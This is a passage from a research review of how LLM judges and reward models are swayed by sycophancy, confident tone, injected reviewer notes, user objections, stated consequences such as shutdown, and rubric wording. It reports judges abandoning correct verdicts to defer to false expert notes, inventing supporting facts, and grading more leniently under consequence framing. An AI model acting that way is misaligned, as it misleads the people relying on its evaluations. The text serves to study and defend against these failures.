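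The effect also depends on the factor *p*(1 − *p*). If the base model never agrees with the false belief, *p* is zero and training has no agreement to amplify, however highly the reward model scores it. The effect is strongest when the base model is about equally likely to give either answer.

The fourth theorem shows how the reward depends on people's choices, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model describes those choices exactly and that there is unlimited data. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same request, P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer. The average of the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over all such pairs equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting.

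This average can favor one side even when the other wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurdly flattering and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds, however, are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is on average slightly higher for corrections. The margins in the 2026 audit count wins and losses, so they aren't enough to predict the effect of training on the same data.

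A fifth theorem relaxes the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. The reward will still favor agreement on average if people's tilt towards it is large enough compared with the model's error. The sixth describes the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses the false belief. In the first row of the table, the penalty would be exactly 1. In practice, someone has to detect which answers agree, and Shapira and colleagues mention an LLM judge as one option.

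They also tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, and public reward models scored them. The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions and for correction on the rest. As *N* grew, best-of-*N* sampling produced more agreement on the questions where the reward favored agreement and less on the others.

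This may also help explain some mixed results from 2023. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake and adopting a user's wrong answer. But repeating mistakes and giving biased feedback both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In Shapira and colleagues' account, a reward model's effect on agreement also depends on what the base model tends to write and how strongly training optimizes for reward.

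The experiment has two limits. The reward models had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and deployed ones are often much larger. The agreeing and correcting replies also came from different instructions, and the one for agreement told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which leaves little room for hedging. Shapira and colleagues warn that the reward models may have responded partly to an assertive or encouraging style. Some of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for confidence.

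### Confidence in human ratings

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone changes how people rate an answer. They asked five models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do something. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively. Other versions of the instruction varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

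The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. In effect, a confident tone made wrong answers more likely to be marked free of factual errors. The same happened with inconsistencies, where an answer misstated information from the request.

Crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written under no special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which would explain why they contained fewer errors. The instruction therefore changed the content as well as the tone, so this wasn't a clean test of wording alone. Still, a rater responding only to the content should also have found fewer errors in the cautious answers.

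Cautious instructions also raised the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as refusals, from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error comparison and report that including them did not significantly change the conclusions. But hedged answers and refusals can occur together in preference data. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, refusing lowered overall quality scores more than any other fault, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. A reward model might therefore learn to penalize hedges partly because they tend to appear in unhelpful answers.

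Overall quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This doesn't show which causes which, and good answers may sound more assertive because they are good. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, while Cohere's Command 52B, trained on preference scores by another method, sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness faster than quality, but call it preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

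Sharma and colleagues' regression found a similar pattern in human choices that developers have used in training. One feature recorded which answer was more "authoritative", meaning confident, commanding or forceful, and perhaps short on nuance. In some of their checks, this feature predicted the human choice better than whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The regression also included truthfulness and informativeness, so the effect probably doesn't arise only because confident answers are more correct or detailed. However, GPT-4 labeled the features, and it may have labeled confident answers as more truthful.

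*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also examined RLHF datasets and found a human bias against uncertain language. It argues that this bias makes the trained models reluctant to express uncertainty, which encourages people to rely on them too much. It adds that the problem would remain under other training methods, such as direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model but still trains the assistant on the recorded choices.

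### Confidence in reward models

Reward models can have the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) studied models that state how confident they are in their answers. It found that reward models favored high stated confidence regardless of answer quality, and that RLHF made the assistants overstate their confidence.

The paper proposes two remedies, both variants of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training, so that its scores better reflect whether an answer's stated confidence fits its quality. The second adjusts each reward during training by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced the gap between the assistants' stated confidence and their performance, while keeping overall performance close to that of standard PPO. Only the first would help someone who uses a reward model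 as a judge, because the second doesn't change the reward model itself.

The evidence on confidence is older than the evidence on agreement. It comes from human ratings and reward models from 2023 and 2024, while the 2026 audit measured how agreeable answers were but not how confident they sounded. The audit's method would also work well for confidence. A grader could check whether each answer's confidence was justified, and the margins would then show whether people reward confidence in general or mainly when the answer is correct.

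### From assistants to judges

Reward models learn from preference data and judge answers by scoring them, and several of these studies measured those scores directly. The 45% preference for persuasive falsehoods on the hardest misconceptions is therefore a judge's error rate, although it comes from one old reward model and a set of deliberately persuasive replies.

None of these three studies tested whether an assistant prompted to grade gives different grades after training on more agreeable preference data, so that link is an inference. Sharma and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues measured how optimization changes a model's own answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on the preference data they audited, and their separate training experiment varied the wording of rubrics.

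Sycophancy learned as an assistant might carry over to judging, because whoever writes the judge prompt is in the user's position. A model that has learned to go along with a user's stated beliefs could treat a remark such as "this answer is probably right" the same way. This would make it sensitive to cues about the expected verdict, but would not by itself make it favor a confident answer, since that answer is the material under review and not the user's opinion.

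Inferring that a judge will favor confidence takes another step, because RLHF may teach a model to write confidently without teaching it to reward confidence in others. A model could hedge little in its own writing and still notice when another model's certainty is unfounded. Reward models do reward confidence, but an assistant learns from their scores only through the changes they make to its own writing.

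Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data will favor agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the request also chooses between the answers, because people who hold a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, had by far the largest margin on invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. An LLM judge normally grades answers to someone else's question, but it may still share that person's misconception.

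The idea that judges simply carry over agreeableness from training also fits poorly with recent code-review studies, where the judges were strict. The twelve models Mahmud tested rejected correct hardware modules far more often than they passed faulty ones. If training had taught them to approve of whatever they read, they should have made the opposite error more often. The same models could still have a narrower habit of deferring to the user, which the code-review prompts didn't test because they didn't say which verdict anyone hoped for.

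The habit may also come from earlier stages of training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that training on ordinary text and example conversations had probably contributed. A judge could have learned from the same kind of training that people who sound sure are often right.

A direct test would train two copies of one base model on preference data that differ only in how much they reward agreement or confidence. Both copies would then grade the same labelled answers, with and without a cue. If the copy trained on data that rewarded these traits more showed more harmful flips, the preference data would be a cause. Without such a test, researchers can measure how much a cue shifts an existing judge's verdicts, but not how much of that shift comes from human preferences.

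## Judge prompts that state an expected verdict or its consequences

A judge prompt often contains more than a task and a rubric. A developer may paste in a reviewer's comment, a label from a cheaper model that screened the work first, or the name of the model that produced the work. Some prompts include the consequences of a low score for the candidate. A user who dislikes a verdict may also object and ask again. Any of these can act as an expectation cue.

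Some of these cues deserve more weight than others. An expert's verdict on the same work is evidence of its quality, though it may be wrong. A majority opinion is usually weaker evidence, and the consequences of a grade are not evidence of quality.

### One false note from a reviewer

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how a reported earlier verdict affects judges that should be hard to mislead because they can check results themselves. To grade each agent run, the judges had its full record and tools to run code, query databases and open files. The roughly 980 runs came from five datasets: database tasks, file tasks and web research from AJ-Bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and software bug fixes from SWE-Bench Verified. Automatic checkers supplied the correct verdicts.

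Each judge first graded every run three times without a note, and the majority grade counted as its verdict. The researchers then added a one-sentence note that contradicted this verdict, and the judge graded the run three more times. If the judge had passed the run, the note reported that a domain expert had "determined with confidence" that the agent left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, the expert had supposedly found that the agent met them all. The note contained no facts about the run.

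| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if only correct verdicts get an opposing note | Accuracy if every verdict gets an opposing note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

The note overturned some correct verdicts for every judge on every dataset. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 40%, which is close to the overall rate for Opus 4.7, but the rate was higher for some combinations of judge and dataset. On database tasks, the note overturned 36 of Qwen3-235B's 47 correct verdicts, or 77%. Accuracy is higher in the last column because an opposing note is true whenever the judge was wrong, and some of these notes led the judge to correct its verdict.

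Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with false notes. Sonnet 4.6 looks the most robust, but about half of the runs came from SWE-Bench Verified, where it abandoned only 10 of 393 correct verdicts. On the other four datasets, it abandoned 20%. Sonnet had produced the SWE-Bench Verified runs itself, so Brown and colleagues suspect that it favored its own work.

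Even a weak note, in which an unnamed person admitted to having only skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished, overturned 11% of correct verdicts when each combination of judge and dataset counted equally, and 8% when each run did. The expert's note overturned 31% and 26%, respectively. All these rates include verdicts that would have changed on a simple repeat. Taking the majority of three judge runs removes much of this noise but not all of it, so part of the weak note's 8% may be chance. Noise can't explain most of the expert note's 26%, because the weak note's 8% should include about the same amount of noise.

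### Which notes move the judge most

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note matter by changing one at a time, with Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge. They gave it failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of fault, and asked which ones each run contained. The note named every fault on the list. They then took the faults the judge had left unmarked without the note and measured what share it marked when the note was included. If the judge marked two of seven faults without the note and three more with it, the score would be three out of five, or 60%.

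| Feature | Share of the remaining faults that the judge marked |
|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the faults are present: 65%; asks the judge to check for them: 22% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%; reviewer: 69%; no source: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier LLM judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
| Position | System prompt: 77%; user message after the run: 66%; inside the run as an agent's message: 43% |

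Verdicts differ most between prompts that state that a fault exists and prompts that ask the judge to look for one. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. It therefore seems safer to give a judge a reviewer's doubts as things to check than as conclusions.

The smaller differences are less certain. Two notes in which an expert said the faults were present scored 65% and 80%, so a gap of that size between two sources could come from phrasing. There was also no answer key for the individual faults, and some of the extra ones may have been real, so the scores measure how far the note moved the judge rather than how many mistakes it caused.

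### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note, and sorted the failures into three types:

- In over-trust, the judge checks the work, reaches the right conclusion and then adopts the expert's verdict anyway.
- In hallucination, it invents a fact or a requirement that supports the note.
- In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note is right and skips a check that it had made without the note.

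Over-trust is clearest in a database task where an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a table. Without a note, the judge checked the table and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, the judge made similar checks and wrote that the database strongly indicated success, but failed the run because the expert had "independently verified failure".

In a case of hallucination, the judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it for supposedly working in the wrong directory. The under-investigation example involved a false PASS note about an agent that had made up a 12-row table instead of analyzing a database of about 300,000 employees. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and gave the run 25 out of 100 for completeness, but with the note it never queried those tables and gave 95.

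Over-trust made up 75% of the harmful flips for Opus and 67% for Sonnet, while the two open-weight judges had a more even mix. A panel of three models assigned these labels by vote, so Brown and colleagues had three people independently label 97 of the flips. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel agreed with them on 74% of the flips, but it labeled 26 as hallucination, compared with their 9. The human labels support the main finding, but the panel's figures for hallucination are probably too high.

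The two Claude judges were also more likely to give in when they took more steps, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling such a judge to look harder won't solve the problem. However, the judges chose how many steps to take. Difficult runs probably need more steps and leave more room for doubt, which could produce the same correlation. The open-weight judges gave in less often when they took more steps.

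### FAIL notes did more damage than PASS notes

Sycophancy suggests a judge that is too kind, but on four of the five datasets the notes more often made judges reject correct work.

| Dataset | Correct PASS verdicts that a FAIL note overturned | Correct FAIL verdicts that a PASS note overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
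| Software bug fixes | 21% | 36% |

A FAIL note makes judges pass fewer correct runs, and a PASS note makes them pass more wrong ones. On file tasks, a false FAIL note on every correct run would roughly halve the share of correct runs that pass. A false PASS note on every wrong run would make the judges pass 18% of the wrong runs they had caught.

One possible reason is that a single unmet requirement justifies a FAIL, while a PASS requires the judge to be satisfied with everything. In one web research task, an answer named a source in a footnote but did not include a link. The judge accepted this when there was no note, but treated it as a failure when the note said FAIL. A judge looking for a defect can often find one like this in a long run.

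Bug fixes were the exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' own passing tests made it hard to persuade a judge to change a PASS, and that the models may have seen this popular benchmark in training. Bug fixes made up half of all the runs, so they hide the pattern in the overall figures for two of the four judges. With bug fixes excluded, FAIL notes did more damage for all four.

This asymmetry is separate from the bias judges show without a cue. Each percentage is a share of the verdicts the judge had already got right in that direction, so a tendency to fail too much work would not alone produce the asymmetry.

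### Four countermeasures

Brown and colleagues tried four defenses with Sonnet 4.6:

- The warning is one line in the system prompt. It tells the judge that any earlier review or stated outcome may be unreliable, and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- The evidence checklist makes the judge work out the task's requirements, cite something it observed for each one, and pass the run only if all of them have support.
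- The learned instructions are a page of advice on checking work, which the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs.
- The second look is a separate pass, without tools, that reverses a FAIL if the judge has not cited a specific failure.

The table gives harmful flips as a share of the verdicts that were correct without the note, and helpful flips as a share of the verdicts that were wrong without it. The last column combines the two rates for a judge that would get 75 of 100 runs right without a note but receives an opposing note on every run.

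| Defense | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change in correct verdicts per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −0.8 |
| Learned instructions | 8% | 13% | −2.8 |
| Second look | 16% | 29% | −4.8 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −7.3 |

The one-line warning was the simplest defense and the most effective. It removed more than half of the helpful flips, but it still made the judge more accurate in this test because there were three times as many correct verdicts to protect as wrong ones to fix. The evidence checklist did worse than no defense because it prevented few harmful flips and many helpful ones.

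These results are probably optimistic. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of cue the judge would face, and the learned instructions state that a claim of expert review is not evidence. Neither was tested on a kind of cue that its writers did not expect. The second look can only help against FAIL notes, since it is never applied to a PASS. The starting rate of 18% is higher than Sonnet's 11% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

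### Ignoring an earlier verdict or weighing it

If earlier verdicts are usually right, a judge that ignores them loses useful information. Brown and colleagues therefore argue against completely hiding notes that report these verdicts. They want a judge to treat such a note as a reason to investigate, and to accept the note's conclusion only if the evidence supports it.

In the experiment, a note sometimes led the judge to investigate more thoroughly. In one case, an agent claimed a film was on a director's published list of favorites, but the page had blocked the judge's access. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true. With a FAIL note, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't there. About a third of the flips to a correct verdict came from better investigation. Another 38% came from a new reading of the same evidence, and in the remaining 29% the judge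 just adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

Whether the warning is worth using depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose again that the judge is right 75% of the time, that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, and that the flip rates stay the same. If *r* is the share of notes that are right, the judge's accuracy in percent is

without the warning: 75 − 13.5 × (1 − r) + 7.5 × r

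with the warning: 75 − 3.75 × (1 − r) + 3 × r

In each line, the first change shows correct verdicts that false notes make wrong, and the second shows wrong verdicts that true notes correct.

| Share of notes that are right | Accuracy without the warning | Accuracy with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| 70% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

The two lines cross at about 68%, so the warning helps only when the notes are right less often than that. Above that point, the judge does better without it. The judge doesn't weigh the note well in either condition. If the notes are right 90% of the time, for example, following them without a judge would work better than using the judge with or without the warning.

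Developers often add a judge to check an earlier review, but a judge that has read the review can't check it independently. If the judge agrees, nobody can tell whether it found the same thing or copied the answer. It is safer to collect the judge's verdict without showing it the review, and then compare the two. Where they disagree, a person or a second judge can look at the specific reasons.

### Majority opinions and famous names

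Claims about what most people think have less effect on recent judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in their CALM benchmark, which also includes a test that replaces the neutral labels on the answers with the names of well-known models. The LLM judges of the time still had significant biases on some of the benchmark's tests.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated both tests on newer judges. They used 439 pairs of answers, and the claimed majority, from 60% to 90%, always favored the worse one. They also sent each original prompt twice to see how often the verdict changed without any cue. Their measure subtracts this noise:

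excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a repeat

They counted a judge as biased only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lay above 5 in 100. None of the five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met this threshold for majority opinions or famous names. Small effects could still exist. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance when it read about a majority. The prompt also told the judges to ignore the assistants' names, which may partly explain the result for names.

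Typed decision models were less resistant. These models, mostly fine-tuned LLMs, return a probability for each allowed option and write no explanation. The majority claim biased five of the eight, and famous names biased three. The majority claim changed 26% and 27% of verdicts in the two models built on Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 6% in the original model. A developer who switches to a cheaper version of a judge can therefore introduce a bias that the original hardly had. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the form of the request or the missing explanation causes the difference.

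The evidence doesn't show that the newest judges would also resist the expert's note. Lukassen and colleagues tested later models than Brown and colleagues did, but with a weaker cue and shorter material. Neither study gave both kinds of cue to the same judges.

### Judging a dispute that includes "Me"

A prompt can also reveal whose side its writer is on. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used Wikipedia discussions that ended in a personal attack. They replaced one participant's username with "Me" and left everything else unchanged. Four models then answered whether there was an attack, who made it, and whose behavior was more problematic. In half the conditions, the researchers removed the attack from the transcript.

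When the attacker was renamed "Me", the share of judgments that blamed the attacker fell from 66.7% to 58.5% with the attack visible, and from 48.2% to 38.3% with it hidden. Correct identification of the attacker fell by about six points in both conditions, but the models detected that an attack had happened almost as well as before. The cue had the largest effect on questions that required the most judgment, and its effect was larger when the key evidence was missing.

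Farzi and colleagues also report that up to 40.6% of the judgments that had blamed the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me". Much of this could be noise, because in the same hidden condition 17.1% of correct answers about whether an attack occurred also changed, even though the overall rate moved by only 0.2 points. The 9.9-point drop in blame is a better measure of the tilt.

Most of that drop came from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 18 to 22 points. GPT-4.1 mini lost only one or two. All four models are now dated. Labeling an innocent participant "Me" appeared to improve the verdicts, but mainly when there were only two speakers. When the attack was visible, the gain in identifying the attacker fell from 13.1 points with two speakers to −0.7 with six. In a two-person conversation, a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only choose the other person, so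 it can be right without understanding the dispute.

### A user who objects

A user who disputes a verdict in the same conversation strongly hints at the verdict they want. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) measured the effect of this hint on eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. It then saw a conflicting answer from another model, either as a user's objection or alongside its own answer with a request to choose the more accurate one. About half of the original answers were correct.

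| How the model saw the other answer | Switched when originally right | Switched when originally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers together | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Objection with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal objection with only an answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Seven of the eight models switched more often when a user raised the reasoning as an objection than when the same reasoning appeared in a side-by-side comparison, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The side-by-side comparison also had the largest gap between good and bad switches, at 24.6 points. Kim and Khashabi therefore recommend starting a new session and asking for an evaluation when an answer is in doubt. This is sensible advice for disputed grades too.

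The flat statement, "The answer should be C," was the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. But the statement can also sound like a correction that the user expects the model to accept, while the formal objection with only an answer asked the model to consider its own earlier analysis. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from that of tone. Brown and colleagues later found a similar difference between stating a fault and asking the judge to check for one. The models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment were defending their own answers, so the rates may not carry over to a judge defending a grade it gave someone else.

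### Consequences for the candidate

A prompt can make one verdict seem more desirable without stating which verdict is expected. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges the consequences of their grades. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one general benchmark, MT-Bench. The responses were safe, subtly harmful, openly harmful or refusals. Three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled each response SAFE or UNSAFE.

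The system prompt was either neutral or stated one of three consequences: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would reach millions of users. The design called for 18,240 judgments across the four prompts and three judges.

The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful HarmBench responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under a prompt in which high scores would lead to wide deployment, a drop of 9.8 points. This is the most extreme of many results, so it overstates the usual effect. They report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points on the two safety benchmarks, but averaging the individual results in their full tables for each pairing of judge and consequence gives shifts of only −0.3 to −2.6 points.

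Gupta and colleagues' main statistical argument is that, across two safety benchmarks, the share of UNSAFE verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, kind of response and consequence. They calculate that chance would produce this less than once in a thousand tries. Their full tables contain only 56 such combinations, and in ten of those the share did not change, which isn't a sign of leniency. Six of the ten involve refusals that Qwen never called unsafe in the first place, so the share could not fall.

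Of the 62 nonzero shifts, 46 were lenient. The shifts aren't independent, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence. All three consequences are compared with the same neutral run, so if that run happened to be strict, all three shifts would look lenient. Averaging over the consequences leaves 24 results, of which 17 are lenient, 5 are strict and 2 are unchanged. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lenient slightly less than 1% of the time. The judges also graded the same responses. Averaging over them as well leaves eight results, with six lenient, one strict and one almost unchanged, which is too few for a firm conclusion. The tilt toward leniency was much stronger on HarmBench (30 lenient shifts, 3 strict) than on WildGuard (16 lenient, 13 strict).

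Judges seem slightly more lenient on HarmBench when the prompt states consequences, but the evidence doesn't show that the consequences caused this. The neutral prompt was one short sentence, while the others added a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and no prompt added an equally long passage about something irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of wide deployment to make judges stricter, and call the opposite result a paradox. It could mean that the judges favored the candidate whichever consequences the prompt stated, or that any added passage would have had the same effect. Lukassen and colleagues included a neutral note as a control when they tested notes about an assistant's identity, and found that it changed about as many of the decision models' verdicts as the other notes did.

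Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. The lack of any matches is suspicious, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may not have read the reasoning properly. Even a working keyword search would miss a judge that weighed the consequences in other words. In the experiment with reviewers' notes, the reasoning sometimes did show what had influenced the verdict. The judge that marked the correct database run as a failure wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

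## How rubric wording moves verdicts and how to make it neutral

The wording of the criteria in a judge prompt can tilt verdicts even when the prompt contains no reviewer's note, majority opinion or mention of consequences. Some wording changes alter the standard. For example, "fail any error" and "fail serious errors" call for different verdicts on an answer with one small mistake. Other changes, such as replacing "factually correct" with "accurate", should leave every verdict the same. To tell them apart, one can ask whether a careful person applying both versions could reach different verdicts on the same answer.

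### Strict and lenient versions of one policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both kinds of change on the same judges. Each judge read a safety policy and the record of an agent's run, then labelled the run SAFE or UNSAFE. The policy's six criteria covered matters such as fraud, illegal activity and the sharing of user data. The main judges were four small, cheap models, and GPT-5.6-sol served as a larger judge.

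For the deliberate change, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. The strict one used words such as "must not" and "any", and told the judge to choose UNSAFE when in doubt. The lenient one used phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and told the judge to lean towards SAFE in borderline cases. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from UNSAFE to SAFE.

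The judges therefore do respond to the standard in the policy, but the rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary set of runs. In ASSEBench, one of the two benchmarks Weng and colleagues used, the strict and lenient human labels disagree on only about 10% of runs. Such runs make up half of the main sample they drew from that benchmark.

### Why rewording needs a comparison with repeats

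Because a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, one that changes after rewording may have changed by chance. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built a benchmark that separates the two causes. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks, each with two instructions that differed only in wording. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second whether it was "accurate". Every judge received each instruction twice, which gives

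cost of rewording = agreement between runs with the same wording − agreement between runs with different wordings

Rewording the rubric affected Llama 4 Scout much more than DeepSeek V4 Flash when the two judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Llama 4 Scout gave the same score to 97.4% of summaries on a plain repeat and 64.4% under both wordings, a drop of 33.0 points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figure fell 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%. Without the repeats, the two judges would look about equally sensitive to wording.

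The small drop in agreement for DeepSeek V4 Flash doesn't prove that wording has no effect on it. A judge whose verdicts already vary when the same prompt is repeated has less agreement to lose, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where agreement on repeats is below 90%. Among the remaining results, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for true-or-false verdicts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers allowed for the fact that models from one company may share weaknesses, only the first two drops were clearly above their threshold of two points. The true-or-false task is the closest to a PASS or FAIL verdict.

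These figures show how often verdicts change but not in which direction, so they measure instability, not tilt. They are also valid only if the two instructions mean the same thing, which nobody independent checked. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark because one instruction reversed the meaning of the two answers, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

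### Rewrites that should change nothing

Weng and colleagues made the same correction for noise when they tested rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. A model wrote them by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each rewrite preserved six things, including the scope of the policy, its exceptions and the default verdict in uncertain cases. The table's three middle columns show how much more often verdicts changed, in percentage points, after a rewrite than when the test was repeated with the same wording.

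| Judge | Strict to lenient | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Changes on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% |

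Moving the exceptions changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts beyond chance in three of the four small judges, and had no such effect on GPT-5.6-sol. In the three affected judges, it changed roughly three to eight times as many verdicts as the most disruptive rewrite that kept the rubric's meaning. These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

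It is also debatable whether moving an exception is a meaningless change. In the paper's example, the original clause forbids sharing private information without verified authorization. The rewrite first permits sharing with authorization, then calls sharing without it a violation. Another rewrite in the paper follows a similar order, describing safe behavior before unsafe behavior, but the paper classifies it as a change of emphasis because it can alter the default verdict. That rewrite pushed verdicts towards SAFE in three of the four small judges. The same change of order may explain some of the effect of moving exceptions.

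The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear-cut runs under equivalent rewrites. These include changes that would have happened if the same prompt had simply been repeated. GPT-5.6-sol's figure was 31%, even though rewording changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the prompt did.

No wording was safe for every judge. The runs on which verdicts changed were mostly different for any two judges, and GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the small judges under the first policy but the most affected under a second. A developer therefore has to test a rubric with the judge that will use it.

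### Rubrics that reward validation

A rubric writer can also change the standard by accident. Someone who wants an assistant to be supportive may write a rubric that rewards it for agreeing with mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also audited preference data, tested the effect of training a model on such rubrics.

The study used 20 values, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony. They were chosen from 3,602 that had come up in real conversations with AI, after a model searched for those most likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. In the supportiveness rubric, the best responses "validate" the user's views. In the social harmony rubric, they "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a rubric that favored its opposite, usually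 accuracy or candid criticism.

The researchers trained 41 copies of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps, one for each of the 40 rubrics and one with a neutral judge. For every request, the model wrote eight answers, and GPT-OSS-120B scored each one from 1 to 5. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight answers) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

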